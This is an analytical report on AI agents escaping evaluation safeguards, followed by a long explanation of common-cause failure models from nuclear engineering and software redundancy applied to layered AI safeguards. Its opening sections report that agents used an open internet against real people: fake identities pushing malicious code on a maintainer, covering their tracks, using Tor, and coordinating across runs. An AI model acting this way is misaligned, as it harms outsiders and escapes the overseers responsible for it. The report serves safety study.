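Irregular argues that the incident with the real domain shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in. That argument is fair about the models' skill but less convincing about their behaviour, because in Anthropic's replays, small changes in what a model had read could change whether it attacked.

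### AISI's open internet

OpenAI had removed safeguards close to the model and expected its barriers to hold whatever the model tried, whereas AISI had removed the barrier to the internet. With the classifiers off and no rule against manipulating people, the safety of outsiders in AISI's test depended on how the models behaved, though AISI does not say that it was counting on them to behave well.

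The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

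These percentages are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Many of the 19 actions were also part of a single line of activity by one agent. As at OpenAI, agents that the testers meant to run separately found a public place to communicate, though these agents had permission to use the internet.

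In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Agents also sent files and messages to real people, some containing malicious code, and planted instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

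No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's other systems. The sandbox separated the agents only from AISI's own network, so with the internet open it did not protect outsiders. The maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment did more to limit the damage than any barrier AISI had built, though neither had agreed to serve as a safeguard in an AI evaluation. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close.

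AISI noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Mythos 5 behaved badly in both Anthropic's tests and AISI's, which is evidence that the model itself was part of the cause. AISI had given its agents internet access to use, so a false assurance like the one in Anthropic's prompt is unlikely to explain what Mythos 5 did there. AISI remains cautious about how far the agents understood that their actions were real, and says its analysis so far is mixed.

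Newer models seem to do better, but the reasons are disputed. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suspects that better training explains much of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models are better trained or more aware that they are in a test. If awareness is the reason, the improvement could disappear when a model reaches a real system.

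### Broken tasks and late discoveries

In all three organisations' tests, some of the agents that caused trouble had no honest way to finish their tasks. OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had ever solved, and Anthropic's research model had lost its target. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. A badly written test can therefore lead to more attempts to get past containment. This explains only part of the trouble, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

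The discoveries also depended on one another. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without Hugging Face's announcement, the Anthropic incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. The known cases are therefore a minimum, because they come from organisations that had a reason to look.

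METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

Outside checks have been uneven, and the details of the Anthropic and AISI cases still come mostly from the testers and their contractor. METR signed an agreement with Anthropic for an investigation, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. AISI said it also intended to work with METR. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal risk report from August, so it cannot confirm what happened in individual runs.

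| Tester | Safeguards removed or relaxed | Safeguard trusted | How it failed | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers, production prompt, review of actions | Containment | Agents got out through a shared package service | Hugging Face first; OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Classifiers, usual monitoring | Containment | The internet connection was open by mistake | Anthropic, searching old records: about three months after the April runs and seven after the January run |
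| AISI | Classifiers, limits on internet access | In practice, the models' training | Agents used the open internet against real people | AISI's general security monitoring, after three days |

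## How do engineers calculate the risk that redundant parts fail together?

OpenAI's agents used one package service to get around both its container and network controls, which had looked like separate barriers. Engineers face the same problem with pumps, valves and generators, and have had short formulas for it since the 1970s. These formulas show how even a small shared weakness can remove much of the benefit of adding a second part.

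### A cause and a way for it to spread

*Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, a 1992 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces common-cause failures to shared root causes, but a root cause alone is not enough. For example, a worn bearing stops one pump but not the pump next to it. For one cause to stop both pumps, they must also have what engineers call a coupling factor, something in common that exposes them both to that cause.

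*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats a standard example in which a pump fails because the air around it is too humid. Maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly, and a steam leak later filled the room with moisture. If the same crew had also left a second pump's cabinet in that room unsealed, the leak could have stopped both pumps. The coupling factors would have been the shared maintenance and room.

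NUREG/CR-5485, a guide to common-cause failures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives six examples of coupling factors. All six have household equivalents.

- Design: two smoke alarms of the same model are both slow to detect a smouldering fire.
- Hardware: two bicycles have brake cables from the same faulty batch.
- Function: a car's two front tyres do the same work, so they wear out at about the same time.
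- Installation: one person fits both locks on a door with screws that are too short.
- Maintenance: someone changes the batteries in every alarm on the same day, from the same old packet.
- Environment: a phone and its spare are in the same bag when it falls in a river.

Engineers can prevent a common-cause failure by removing the cause or by breaking the coupling. They can break the coupling without knowing the cause in advance. Putting the pumps in separate rooms to protect them from a steam leak also protects them from a fire or a burst pipe. It would not protect them from a crew that makes the same mistake in both rooms. Wishart and colleagues point out that most causes in the NRC's failure records can spread through several coupling factors.

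### From one part to a group

Engineers start with the probability that a single part will fail when it is needed, which they call its probability of failure on demand and write as Q. If a backup generator fails to start 10 times in 1,000 attempts, its Q is about 0.01.

Few plants start a generator that often, so engineers also work from the rate at which a part breaks. An idle part can break without anyone noticing until the next test. Suppose a valve breaks once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year. A break then goes unnoticed for about six months on average. The valve is out of action for six months in every 50 years, or 1% of the time, so Q is again 0.01. Testing it twice a year would halve Q.

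Analysts then decide which parts might fail together, and call such a set a common-cause component group. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* says that groups in the agency's plant models usually contain only parts that do the same job in the same system, such as a plant's two emergency diesel generators. The American standard for these models requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But it comes with no guidance on how to weigh these factors, so analysts rely largely on experience.

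The choice of group matters because the formulas cover only causes shared by parts in the same group. Some plants have an extra generator for use in a total loss of power. NRC staff propose leaving it out of the other generators' group if it differs enough from them to need its own failure data. They acknowledge that this understates the risk, since all the generators are likely to have similar maintenance and surroundings.

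### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomics, published the simplest of the formulas in 1974. His beta factor, β, is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a shared cause that also makes every other part in the group fail. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, count 20 such models, including Fleming's original.

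Suppose two parts back each other up, so that the system fails only if both do, and each has the same Q. Fleming's model divides Q into βQ, the probability that a shared cause disables both parts, and (1 − β)Q, the probability that a given part fails for a reason of its own. Failures for separate reasons are independent, so both parts fail that way on the same demand with probability ((1 − β)Q)². Adding the two routes to failure gives

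Q(system) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

(This double-counts the demands on which both routes occur, but they are too rare to matter.) With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1,

Q(system) = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081.

If the parts failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.01², or 0.0001. Shared causes make it about eleven times as high. They account for about 93% of the pair's failures, even though they cause only 10% of each part's failures.

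Once one part has failed, the other fails about 11% of the time (0.001081 ÷ 0.01). Beta is therefore a rough guide to how often B fails when A has failed, which engineers cannot learn by testing A and B separately.

Even a β of 0.01, meaning that one failure in 100 has a shared cause, nearly doubles the pair's failure rate, to about 0.0002 of demands.

Assuming that parts fail independently becomes more misleading as the parts improve. Suppose a plant replaces both parts with ones that fail a tenth as often, so Q = 0.001, and β stays at 0.1. If the parts were independent, the pair would fail 100 times less often than before, on one demand in a million. With shared causes included, it fails only about 11 times less often, on about one demand in 10,000.

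### The floor under extra parts

A third or fourth part helps little. With n parts, any one of which can do the job, the formula becomes βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ, and adding parts reduces only the second term, which covers independent failures.

| Number of parts | Failures per million demands, if independent | Failures per million demands, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
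| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Adding a third part prevents about 80 failures in a million demands, and adding a fourth prevents less than one. The shared cause accounts for the other 1,000, and more parts of the same kind would not prevent them. Halving β to 0.05 would cut the original pair's failures to about 590 per million. An engineer with money for a third pump might prevent more failures by using it to move the second pump to another room.

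However, the floor comes partly from Fleming's formula, which assumes that a shared cause always disables every part, no matter how many there are. This assumption is reasonable for a pair, but for larger groups, as Govardhan Rao and colleagues note, the model predicts lower reliability than engineers observe. A shared cause may disable only some of the parts. For example, there might be only enough old batteries for two of three smoke alarms.

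### When a shared cause disables only some of the parts

The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures of a group. It is one of the two models that American nuclear risk studies mainly use, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. An alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly k parts in a group of m:

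αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of events that disabled k parts. A shared cause that disables three pumps counts as one event.

In an invented example, a group of three pumps has had 100 failure events. In 95 of them only one pump failed, in four two pumps failed, and in one all three failed. The alpha factors are then α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.04 and α₃ = 0.01.

To turn these into probabilities, an analyst counts the pump failures in the 100 events, which come to 95 + 8 + 3 = 106. If Q is 0.01 for each pump, the three pumps average 0.03 failures per demand in total, or 0.03 × 100 ÷ 106 = 0.0283 events. One event in 100 disables all three pumps, so a single event disables all three on about 0.00028 of demands. Coincidences, such as a two-pump failure when the third pump is already broken, bring the total probability of losing all three to about 0.00029.

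In the same record, 11 of the 106 pump failures had a shared cause, so β is about 0.104 and the beta-factor model puts the chance of losing all three pumps at about 0.00104. This is three and a half times the alpha-factor figure because the beta-factor model treats every shared-cause failure as the loss of all three pumps.

The third pump also reduces risk more in the alpha-factor calculation. A given pair of these pumps would fail together on about 0.00075 of demands, and adding the third cuts the chance that all of them fail by about 60%. If the pumps were independent, it would cut that chance by 99%. Shared causes still set a minimum failure probability, but it is lower than in Fleming's model and depends on how often a single cause disables every part.

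If the plant needs two of its three pumps to work, the beta-factor model gives the lower chance of failure, about 0.0013 against 0.0017 for the alpha-factor model. The record contains five events in which at least two pumps failed, but the beta-factor model treats the same 11 pump failures as fewer than four events, each of which disables all three pumps. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the simpler model overestimates the risk.

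### Scoring a design that has no failure record

Designers of a new system have no failures to count, but they can use the scoring method in Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. An assessor answers a list of questions about the design and gives points for defences against shared causes of failure. A higher total gives a smaller beta.

Govardhan Rao and colleagues list 13 factors that methods based on the standard take into account. Several concern the equipment, such as how far apart the parts are, how different they are and how complex the system is. Others concern the people who run it, including their procedures, training and safety culture.

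The standard also gives credit for self-tests. It uses β for dangerous failures that stay hidden and a separate factor, β_D, for those that the system's own tests detect:

rate of common-cause failures = λ_DU × β + λ_DD × β_D.

Here λ_DU is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of detected ones. Detection helps because a shared cause does not always disable both parts at once. If heat slowly damages two sensors over a week, an hourly self-test can reveal the first failure in time for someone to save the second sensor, but a yearly inspection probably cannot.

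Suppose a part has four dangerous failures per million hours, and its self-tests detect three of them. With β = 0.1 and β_D = 0.05, the common-cause rate is 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25 per million hours. Without the self-tests it would be 0.4.

A score like this depends on the assessor's judgement, and the assessor's employer may want a low beta. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that most industries start with the standard's method to comply with it, then move to other models once they have data, because a less cautious estimate means fewer safety requirements and lower costs. The later estimates may well be more accurate, but a company has less reason to switch if its data suggest a higher beta. The list of questions is useful whatever the score, because an assessor has to find out what the parts share before giving points.

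### Separating failures by cause

An average alpha factor can mislead people who already know why a part failed. When the NRC judges how serious a mistake at a plant was, it needs to know how likely the same mistake was to also disable the backup. The nuclear industry objected that ordinary alpha factors include causes unrelated to the event. The causal alpha-factor model addresses this with separate alpha factors for five groups of causes: component faults, design, environment, human error and everything else.

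The record of the three pumps shows how this works, if we suppose that its 100 events had the following causes.

| Cause | Failure events | Events that disabled more than one pump | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Human error | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Design | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Environment | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All causes | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The shares, weighted by how common each cause is, average 5%, the same as in the old model. But an analyst who knows that a pump failed because of its environment would use 20%. The difference is smaller in the NRC's starting estimates, where the alphas for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones.

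Both 2026 reviews find serious problems with the method. Separating the data by cause leaves few failures in each group, so analysts have to pool different kinds of parts to get enough data. Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Idaho National Laboratory or the NRC, prefer for now to use alphas based on the type of part, such as a pump or valve.

Wishart and colleagues, who work for the power industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor builder Westinghouse, raise a more basic objection, that the NRC's database allows only one cause for each event. Analysts usually enter the most immediate one. They would probably record the humid pump as an environmental failure, although the unsealed cabinet contributed just as much. Analysts have also coded some events inconsistently. In one case, they attributed a common-cause failure to an installation error but the failures of the individual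 parts to an inadequate procedure.

The resulting estimates are often too uncertain to use. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times its middle. For 5% of entries, the error factor is above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues suggest leaving out every entry with an error factor above 20 and asking experts for an estimate where analysts still need one. That seems sensible, though it makes a method meant to rely on records depend partly on judgement.

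### What the formulas assume

Analysts use beta and alpha factors for shared causes they have not modelled separately. If two pumps run on the same power supply, an analyst can include the supply in the model as a part with its own probability of failure. Ma and colleagues recommend doing the same for a digital control system that operates several pieces of equipment. OpenAI's package service would also belong in a model as a separate part, but someone would first have to notice how much depended on it.

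For the causes that remain, the standard formulas give every part in a group the same Q. This works for two identical generators but not for two safeguards of very different quality. Suppose a filter misses one attack in 10 and a barrier misses one in 1,000. With β = 0.1 and the filter's Q, the shared term is 0.01, which is impossible because the two cannot fail together more often than the barrier fails. Using the barrier's Q gives 0.0001, which is possible, but nothing in the formula shows that it is right.

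Dissimilar parts can fail together even when the formula leaves them out. In 1998, the packing that seals pumps against leaks failed on both a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump at an American nuclear plant. NRC staff recommend against modelling such cases explicitly because there is so little data, and would treat them as an uncertainty in the result.

Analysts also assume that failure rates are fairly stable. The NRC's current estimates use records from 2006 to 2020, which makes sense if pumps fail in much the same way today as they did 15 years ago. But developers replace AI models within months, and a new model may find flaws that its predecessor missed.

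Engineers assume that nothing is deliberately searching for weaknesses, and of their assumptions, this one fits an attack worst. Corrosion that disables one pump does not then target the second, the way an attacker might. Even in a nuclear plant, some causes are not random in the way the formulas require. Debris that blocks a plant's water intake can force the reactor to shut down and also disable equipment that the plant then needs. In the NRC's records, failures from extreme conditions like this are about ten times as likely as the average failure to affect both parts of a pair.

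Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should treat these failures as consequences of the event and remove them from the common-cause data. This would lower the estimates, which the nuclear industry would presumably welcome. The argument is still good, provided that analysts include the event elsewhere in their models.

In an attack, as with the debris, the event that creates the demand also makes the safeguards more likely to fail. But an attacker can also choose where to attack. Q is an average over the demands that engineers have recorded or expect, so it is a poor measure of the risk when an attacker finds one kind of request that both layers miss and sends only that kind.

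Attackers can also keep their progress. Suppose two barriers each stop 99 attempts in 100 and share no weakness. A random hazard has to get past both on the same demand, which takes 10,000 demands on average. An attacker who gets past the first barrier may be able to stay there and work on the second. That takes about 100 attempts at each barrier, or 200 in all, so the calculation for independent barriers overstates the attacker's work by a factor of 50, even though β is zero. OpenAI's agents preserved their progress in a similar way when they left files on the package service for later agents to use.

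The models still suit failures that involve no attacker, such as a wrong network setting, an expired password or the connection mistakenly left open in Anthropic's tests. Reviewers can also use the models to spot implausible claims about attacks. A developer who multiplies two miss rates of one in 100 and reports one in 10,000 is assuming a beta of almost zero, since even β = 0.01 would nearly double the result. A reviewer can ask for evidence that beta is that small. Evaluators can treat the models' result as a lower limit on the risk, because an attacker who can choose and repeat attempts should usually do at least as well as chance.

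## What do failure records of redundant systems show?

Engineers at American nuclear plants can estimate beta and alpha factors from a database of common-cause failures that goes back to 1980. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the database for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The laboratory's staff search plants' failure reports for events in which one cause affected several machines, according to the NRC's guide to the database.

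### How an event gets into the database

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, list four criteria that an event must meet.

- Two or more parts failed or deteriorated at the same plant and in the same system.
- They did so close enough together in time to put the system's success in doubt.
- The failures had a single shared cause, and a coupling factor exposed the other parts in the group to it.
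- No failure of equipment outside the parts caused the event.

The fourth criterion excludes two pumps that stop because their common power supply has failed.

Staff code each event by its cause, its coupling factor and the kind of defence that could have prevented it. Some cases are unclear, such as when one pump fails while its neighbours show early signs of the same damage, so staff also score how badly each part had deteriorated, how close together the failures came and how sure they are that the cause was shared.

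Analysts use these scores to divide an event into fractions. Suppose one of three pumps failed, and staff gave each of the others a one-in-ten chance of failing from the same cause. The event then counts as 0.81 of a single failure (0.9 × 0.9), 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

Staff call an event complete if every part in the group failed outright, at the same time and clearly from the same cause. Only 69 of the 405 events between 1997 and 2020 were complete, so most entries describe a backup that was damaged or partly lost.

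### How often both machines fail

The table gives the latest published estimates for pairs of machines, based on records from 2006 to 2020. Its last column is an illustration that applies the beta-factor formula, assuming each machine fails on 1 in 100 occasions.

| Machine and type of failure | Single failures recorded | Common-cause events recorded | Failure events in 1,000 that disable both machines | How much more often the pair fails than if independent |
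|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pump does not start | 340 | 4 | 11 | 3.1 times |
| Emergency diesel generator does not start | 153 | 1 | 8 | 2.6 times |
| Emergency diesel generator stops running | 182 | 3 | 14 | 3.7 times |

About one failure in 100 involved both generators, a much smaller share than the beta of 0.1 in the earlier worked examples. For failures to start, the beta was about 0.016. Even so, shared causes would account for more than 60% of the occasions on which neither generator started.

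These estimates are uncertain. The figure of 8 in 1,000 is based on a single event, and its plausible range is about 1 to 22 in 1,000. One event among 154 would give about 6 in 1,000, but the estimate is higher because analysts combine each machine's record with an initial estimate for equipment in general, which is about 20 in 1,000. For one kind of steam-driven pump, the database contained no failures to start, so the published figure is the initial estimate.

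An earlier search of the database found four common-cause events among 184 generators that did not start, or 22 in 1,000 (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021, *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*). With so few events, a handful more or fewer can change this rate severalfold.

The highest estimate is for travelling screens, the moving mesh that keeps debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme conditions clog at least one screen of a pair, they clog both about 15 times in 100, because the same weed or ice reaches both. If each screen failed on one occasion in 100, both would fail together about 27 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

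The type of machine matters in less extreme conditions too. In *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023) worked out separate starting estimates for different types. Ma and colleagues (2026) report that the estimates for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% lower than the general ones, while those for valves are 20% to 100% higher and those for strainers, which filter water, are two to three times as high. The differences usually shrink once analysts add each machine's own failure record, but they don't disappear. An engineer who used a pump estimate for strainers would badly underestimate the risk, even within one plant.

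Plants have also improved. The database gained about 33 events a year between 1997 and 2001, but only about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Single failures may have become rarer too, so the count alone does not show that machines became more independent. The general starting estimate for pairs is better evidence. It fell from about 4 failures in 100 to 2 in 100 when analysts replaced records from 1991–2005 with records from 1997–2015. With so few new events to count, Ma and colleagues think analysts may need a new method.

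### What the machines had in common

Ma, Knudsen and colleagues sorted 434 common-cause events by 16 causes and 11 coupling factors, which the table below combines into broader groups.

| Cause | Spread through shared design | Through shared maintenance | Through shared surroundings | Through something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, manufacture or installation | 126 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 154 |
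| Fault or wear inside the part | 26 | 56 | 6 | 4 | 92 |
| Human error or a poor procedure | 8 | 60 | 4 | 5 | 77 |
| Environment | 7 | 5 | 63 | 1 | 76 |
| Other or unknown | 29 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 196 | 137 | 80 | 21 | 434 |

Shared design was the coupling factor in 45% of the events, shared maintenance in 32% and shared surroundings in 18%. The pattern was similar in the 25 events that involved diesel generators, where the coupling factor was design in 14, maintenance in eight and surroundings in three.

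Design errors mainly reached machines of the same design, and environmental causes reached machines in the same place, but faults inside a part spread mostly through maintenance. The maintenance schedule was the coupling factor in 42 events. For example, if staff inspect every pump at the same long intervals, the seals can all wear out through normal use before anyone looks. Shared maintenance can therefore connect failures even when nobody made a mistake while working on the machines.

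In the same study's records of machines that stopped while running, environmental causes disabled more than one machine in 8 of 59 failures (14%), design causes in 7 of 172 (4%), and faults or wear inside the part in 3 of 340 (1%).

Those percentages are probably too high. Staff recorded no known cause for 814 of the 1,657 failures of running machines, but for only one of the 28 common-cause events among them, presumably because they investigate harder when two machines fail. Some of the unexplained single failures must have had environmental or design causes, and counting them would lower the percentages for those causes. The percentages for environmental causes and internal faults are far enough apart that their order is likely to be right.

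### The international record

Nine countries pool their records in the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs. These countries operate 202 reactors, nearly half the world's total. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, count 2,197 events. In 173 of them, every machine in the redundant group failed. In another 267, at least two machines failed, but not all. In the other 80%, machines had deteriorated from a shared cause, but no more than one had failed completely.

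The exchange also records how long it has observed each group of machines, so one can calculate rates from its counts. A shared cause disabled every diesel generator in a group about once in 200 years of observation, and every centrifugal pump in a group about once in 840 years. A country with a few reactors could go decades without such an event, which is why the members share data.

This record includes American plants, so it is not a fully independent check on the American figures. It also counts milder cases, so the two are not directly comparable. Chatri and colleagues used it to estimate parameters for diesel generators and pumps, and their results were close to other published values. They also found that human action in design or operation causes complete failures more often than manufacturing defects do. Manufacturing errors were also a minor cause in the American table, accounting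 for only 13 of its 434 events.

A separate review by the exchange covered 142 events with signs of a poor safety culture. Human actions or inadequate procedures had caused about 77% of them. That percentage partly reflects how the analysts chose the events, but their explanation applies more widely. All the machines in a group usually share a maintenance procedure, and often the same people carry it out. The reviewers suggest assigning different people to work on different machines.

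The exchange recently began collecting failures of digital control equipment. It has ten events so far, and the whole group failed in five of them. That is about one complete failure in 12 years of observation, compared with one in 1,200 years for all equipment. Ten events are far too few for a reliable rate, and members may have begun by submitting cases they already knew about. Still, a high rate would make sense, because identical copies of a program contain the same error and will all fail on the same input. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) lists common-cause failure among the risks that digital systems make hard to assess.

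### Browns Ferry and Fukushima Daiichi

Shared surroundings rank third in the American table, but they were the leading coupling factor in complete failures between 2006 and 2020. Two accidents illustrate how much equipment can fail together when it shares a location.

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam sealing the gap, and the fire spread along the cables into the reactor building. It burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those for pumps and valves that were meant to back each other up. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators kept its fuel under water with pumps that weren't intended for emergency cooling. An NRC review group described the accident in *Recommendations Related to Browns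 Ferry Fire* (1976).

Three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan after an earthquake on 11 March 2011. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its backup generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of the 13 emergency diesel generators working. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident describes how the flood also reached switchgear and batteries. Two of the generators were cooled by air instead of seawater and stayed dry in a separate building, but they were useless because the water had disabled the switchgear that carried their power.

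The generators at Fukushima differed in cooling and position, but the dependence between them was in the equipment that connected them to the reactors. An engineer who compared only the generators would have missed it. Similarly, the fire at Browns Ferry disabled the pumps by burning their cables, while the pumps themselves were undamaged.

The database's fourth criterion appears to exclude failures like these, because they began in equipment outside the pumps and generators. Analysts study fires and floods separately. The reassuring figure of about one failure in 100 therefore leaves out the kind of event behind both accidents. The codes for defences have a similar bias, because staff most often record that better maintenance could have prevented an event and seldom name a physical barrier. Better maintenance is good advice for the events in the database, but a plant that followed only these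 counts would spend too little on walls and flood doors.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

Nuclear plants have regulators, scheduled tests and decades of experience with common-cause failures, yet their redundant pumps and generators still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A developer who treats two AI safeguards as independent is assuming that they are less prone to failing together than this equipment is.

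The numbers come from similar machines doing the same job in one system, so they can't be used to estimate how often a classifier and a sandbox fail together. However, the records support the concern that one administrator could misconfigure both, because shared maintenance was a common coupling factor.

There is no comparable record of AI safeguards from which to calculate better numbers. *System Study* (Ma, 2025), Idaho National Laboratory's study of emergency power at 93 American reactors, used counts of demands, running hours and failures from 1998 to 2024. AI developers have published accounts of incidents, but not how often each safeguard was called on or how often it failed alone.

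Without those counts, nobody can calculate how dependent the safeguards are. Suppose two safeguards failed together in three tests. If only one failed in another 297 tests, then 1% of the tests with a failure involved both. If only one failed in another three tests, the share is 50%. The published incidents are consistent with either figure. They are also a biased sample, because a failure is much more likely to become public if no other safeguard stopped it.

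Collecting enough data would take a long time at the rate of the nuclear industry, where 15 years of records on motor-driven pumps showed four common-cause failures to start. Pooling records would help. The international exchange gives a country access to other members' data on a type of machine if it submits its own complete record for the same period, however few failures it had. A legal agreement protects the confidential details. AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy, and they also share suppliers. The open connection in Irregular's tests affected more than one of its customers, so a warning from the first customer to notice could have protected the others.

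A shared record would also need to include cases where one safeguard failed but another worked, such as when OpenAI's network controls blocked an escaped agent's first attempt to reach the internet.

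## Does building safeguards differently make them fail independently?

Software fails because of design errors rather than wear, so an identical copy would fail in the same way. Engineers who want a useful backup therefore have separate teams write their own programs to the same specification. This is called N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 should fail together on only one in a million.

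### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

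The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs.

Going by the paper's figures, two or more of the 27 programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

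Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program also failed on every one of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. An engineer who used this pair would have gained nothing over using the Virginia program alone.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification.

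Writing the programs separately still helped a great deal. By the paper's counts, two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, about 54 times less often than a single program failed. Independent programs would have failed together on about 0.4 in a million. When one program of a pair failed, the other also failed about 1.8% of the time, close to the figure for backup generators at nuclear plants.

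### The critics' objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programs a classroom exercise that students had written without a proper method and tested on only 200 cases. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing before those 200 cases, and that the programs failed far less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair, because the UCLA researchers may have chosen difficult inputs.

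Another objection was that a six-page specification gave the programmers little room to differ. UCLA's own experiment used a 64-page specification. But Knight and Leveson's was short because they had left out all advice on how to solve the problem. UCLA's prescribed many of the algorithms, so it probably left less room to differ.

Programs don't need identical faults to fail together. Knight and Leveson had found faults in unrelated parts of different programs that caused failures on the same inputs. Their critics' best evidence was that the 82 faults removed from UCLA's six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair. But the UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested for independence, so its fault counts could not contradict Knight and Leveson's results.

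The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a repetition of their experiment. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, including one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on about 921,000 inputs. The resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

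These experiments all used students and fairly small programs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes another in which professionals worked to commercial standards and a backup program masked about 70% of the main program's failures. That is useful protection, but a backup that fails in about 30% of the cases where the main program fails is far from independent. In every controlled experiment the three researchers knew of, multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single programs.

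### Why people who never speak make the same mistakes

If one student gets an exam question wrong, the question was probably hard, so the next student is more likely to get it wrong too, even if neither copied from the other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this idea into a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

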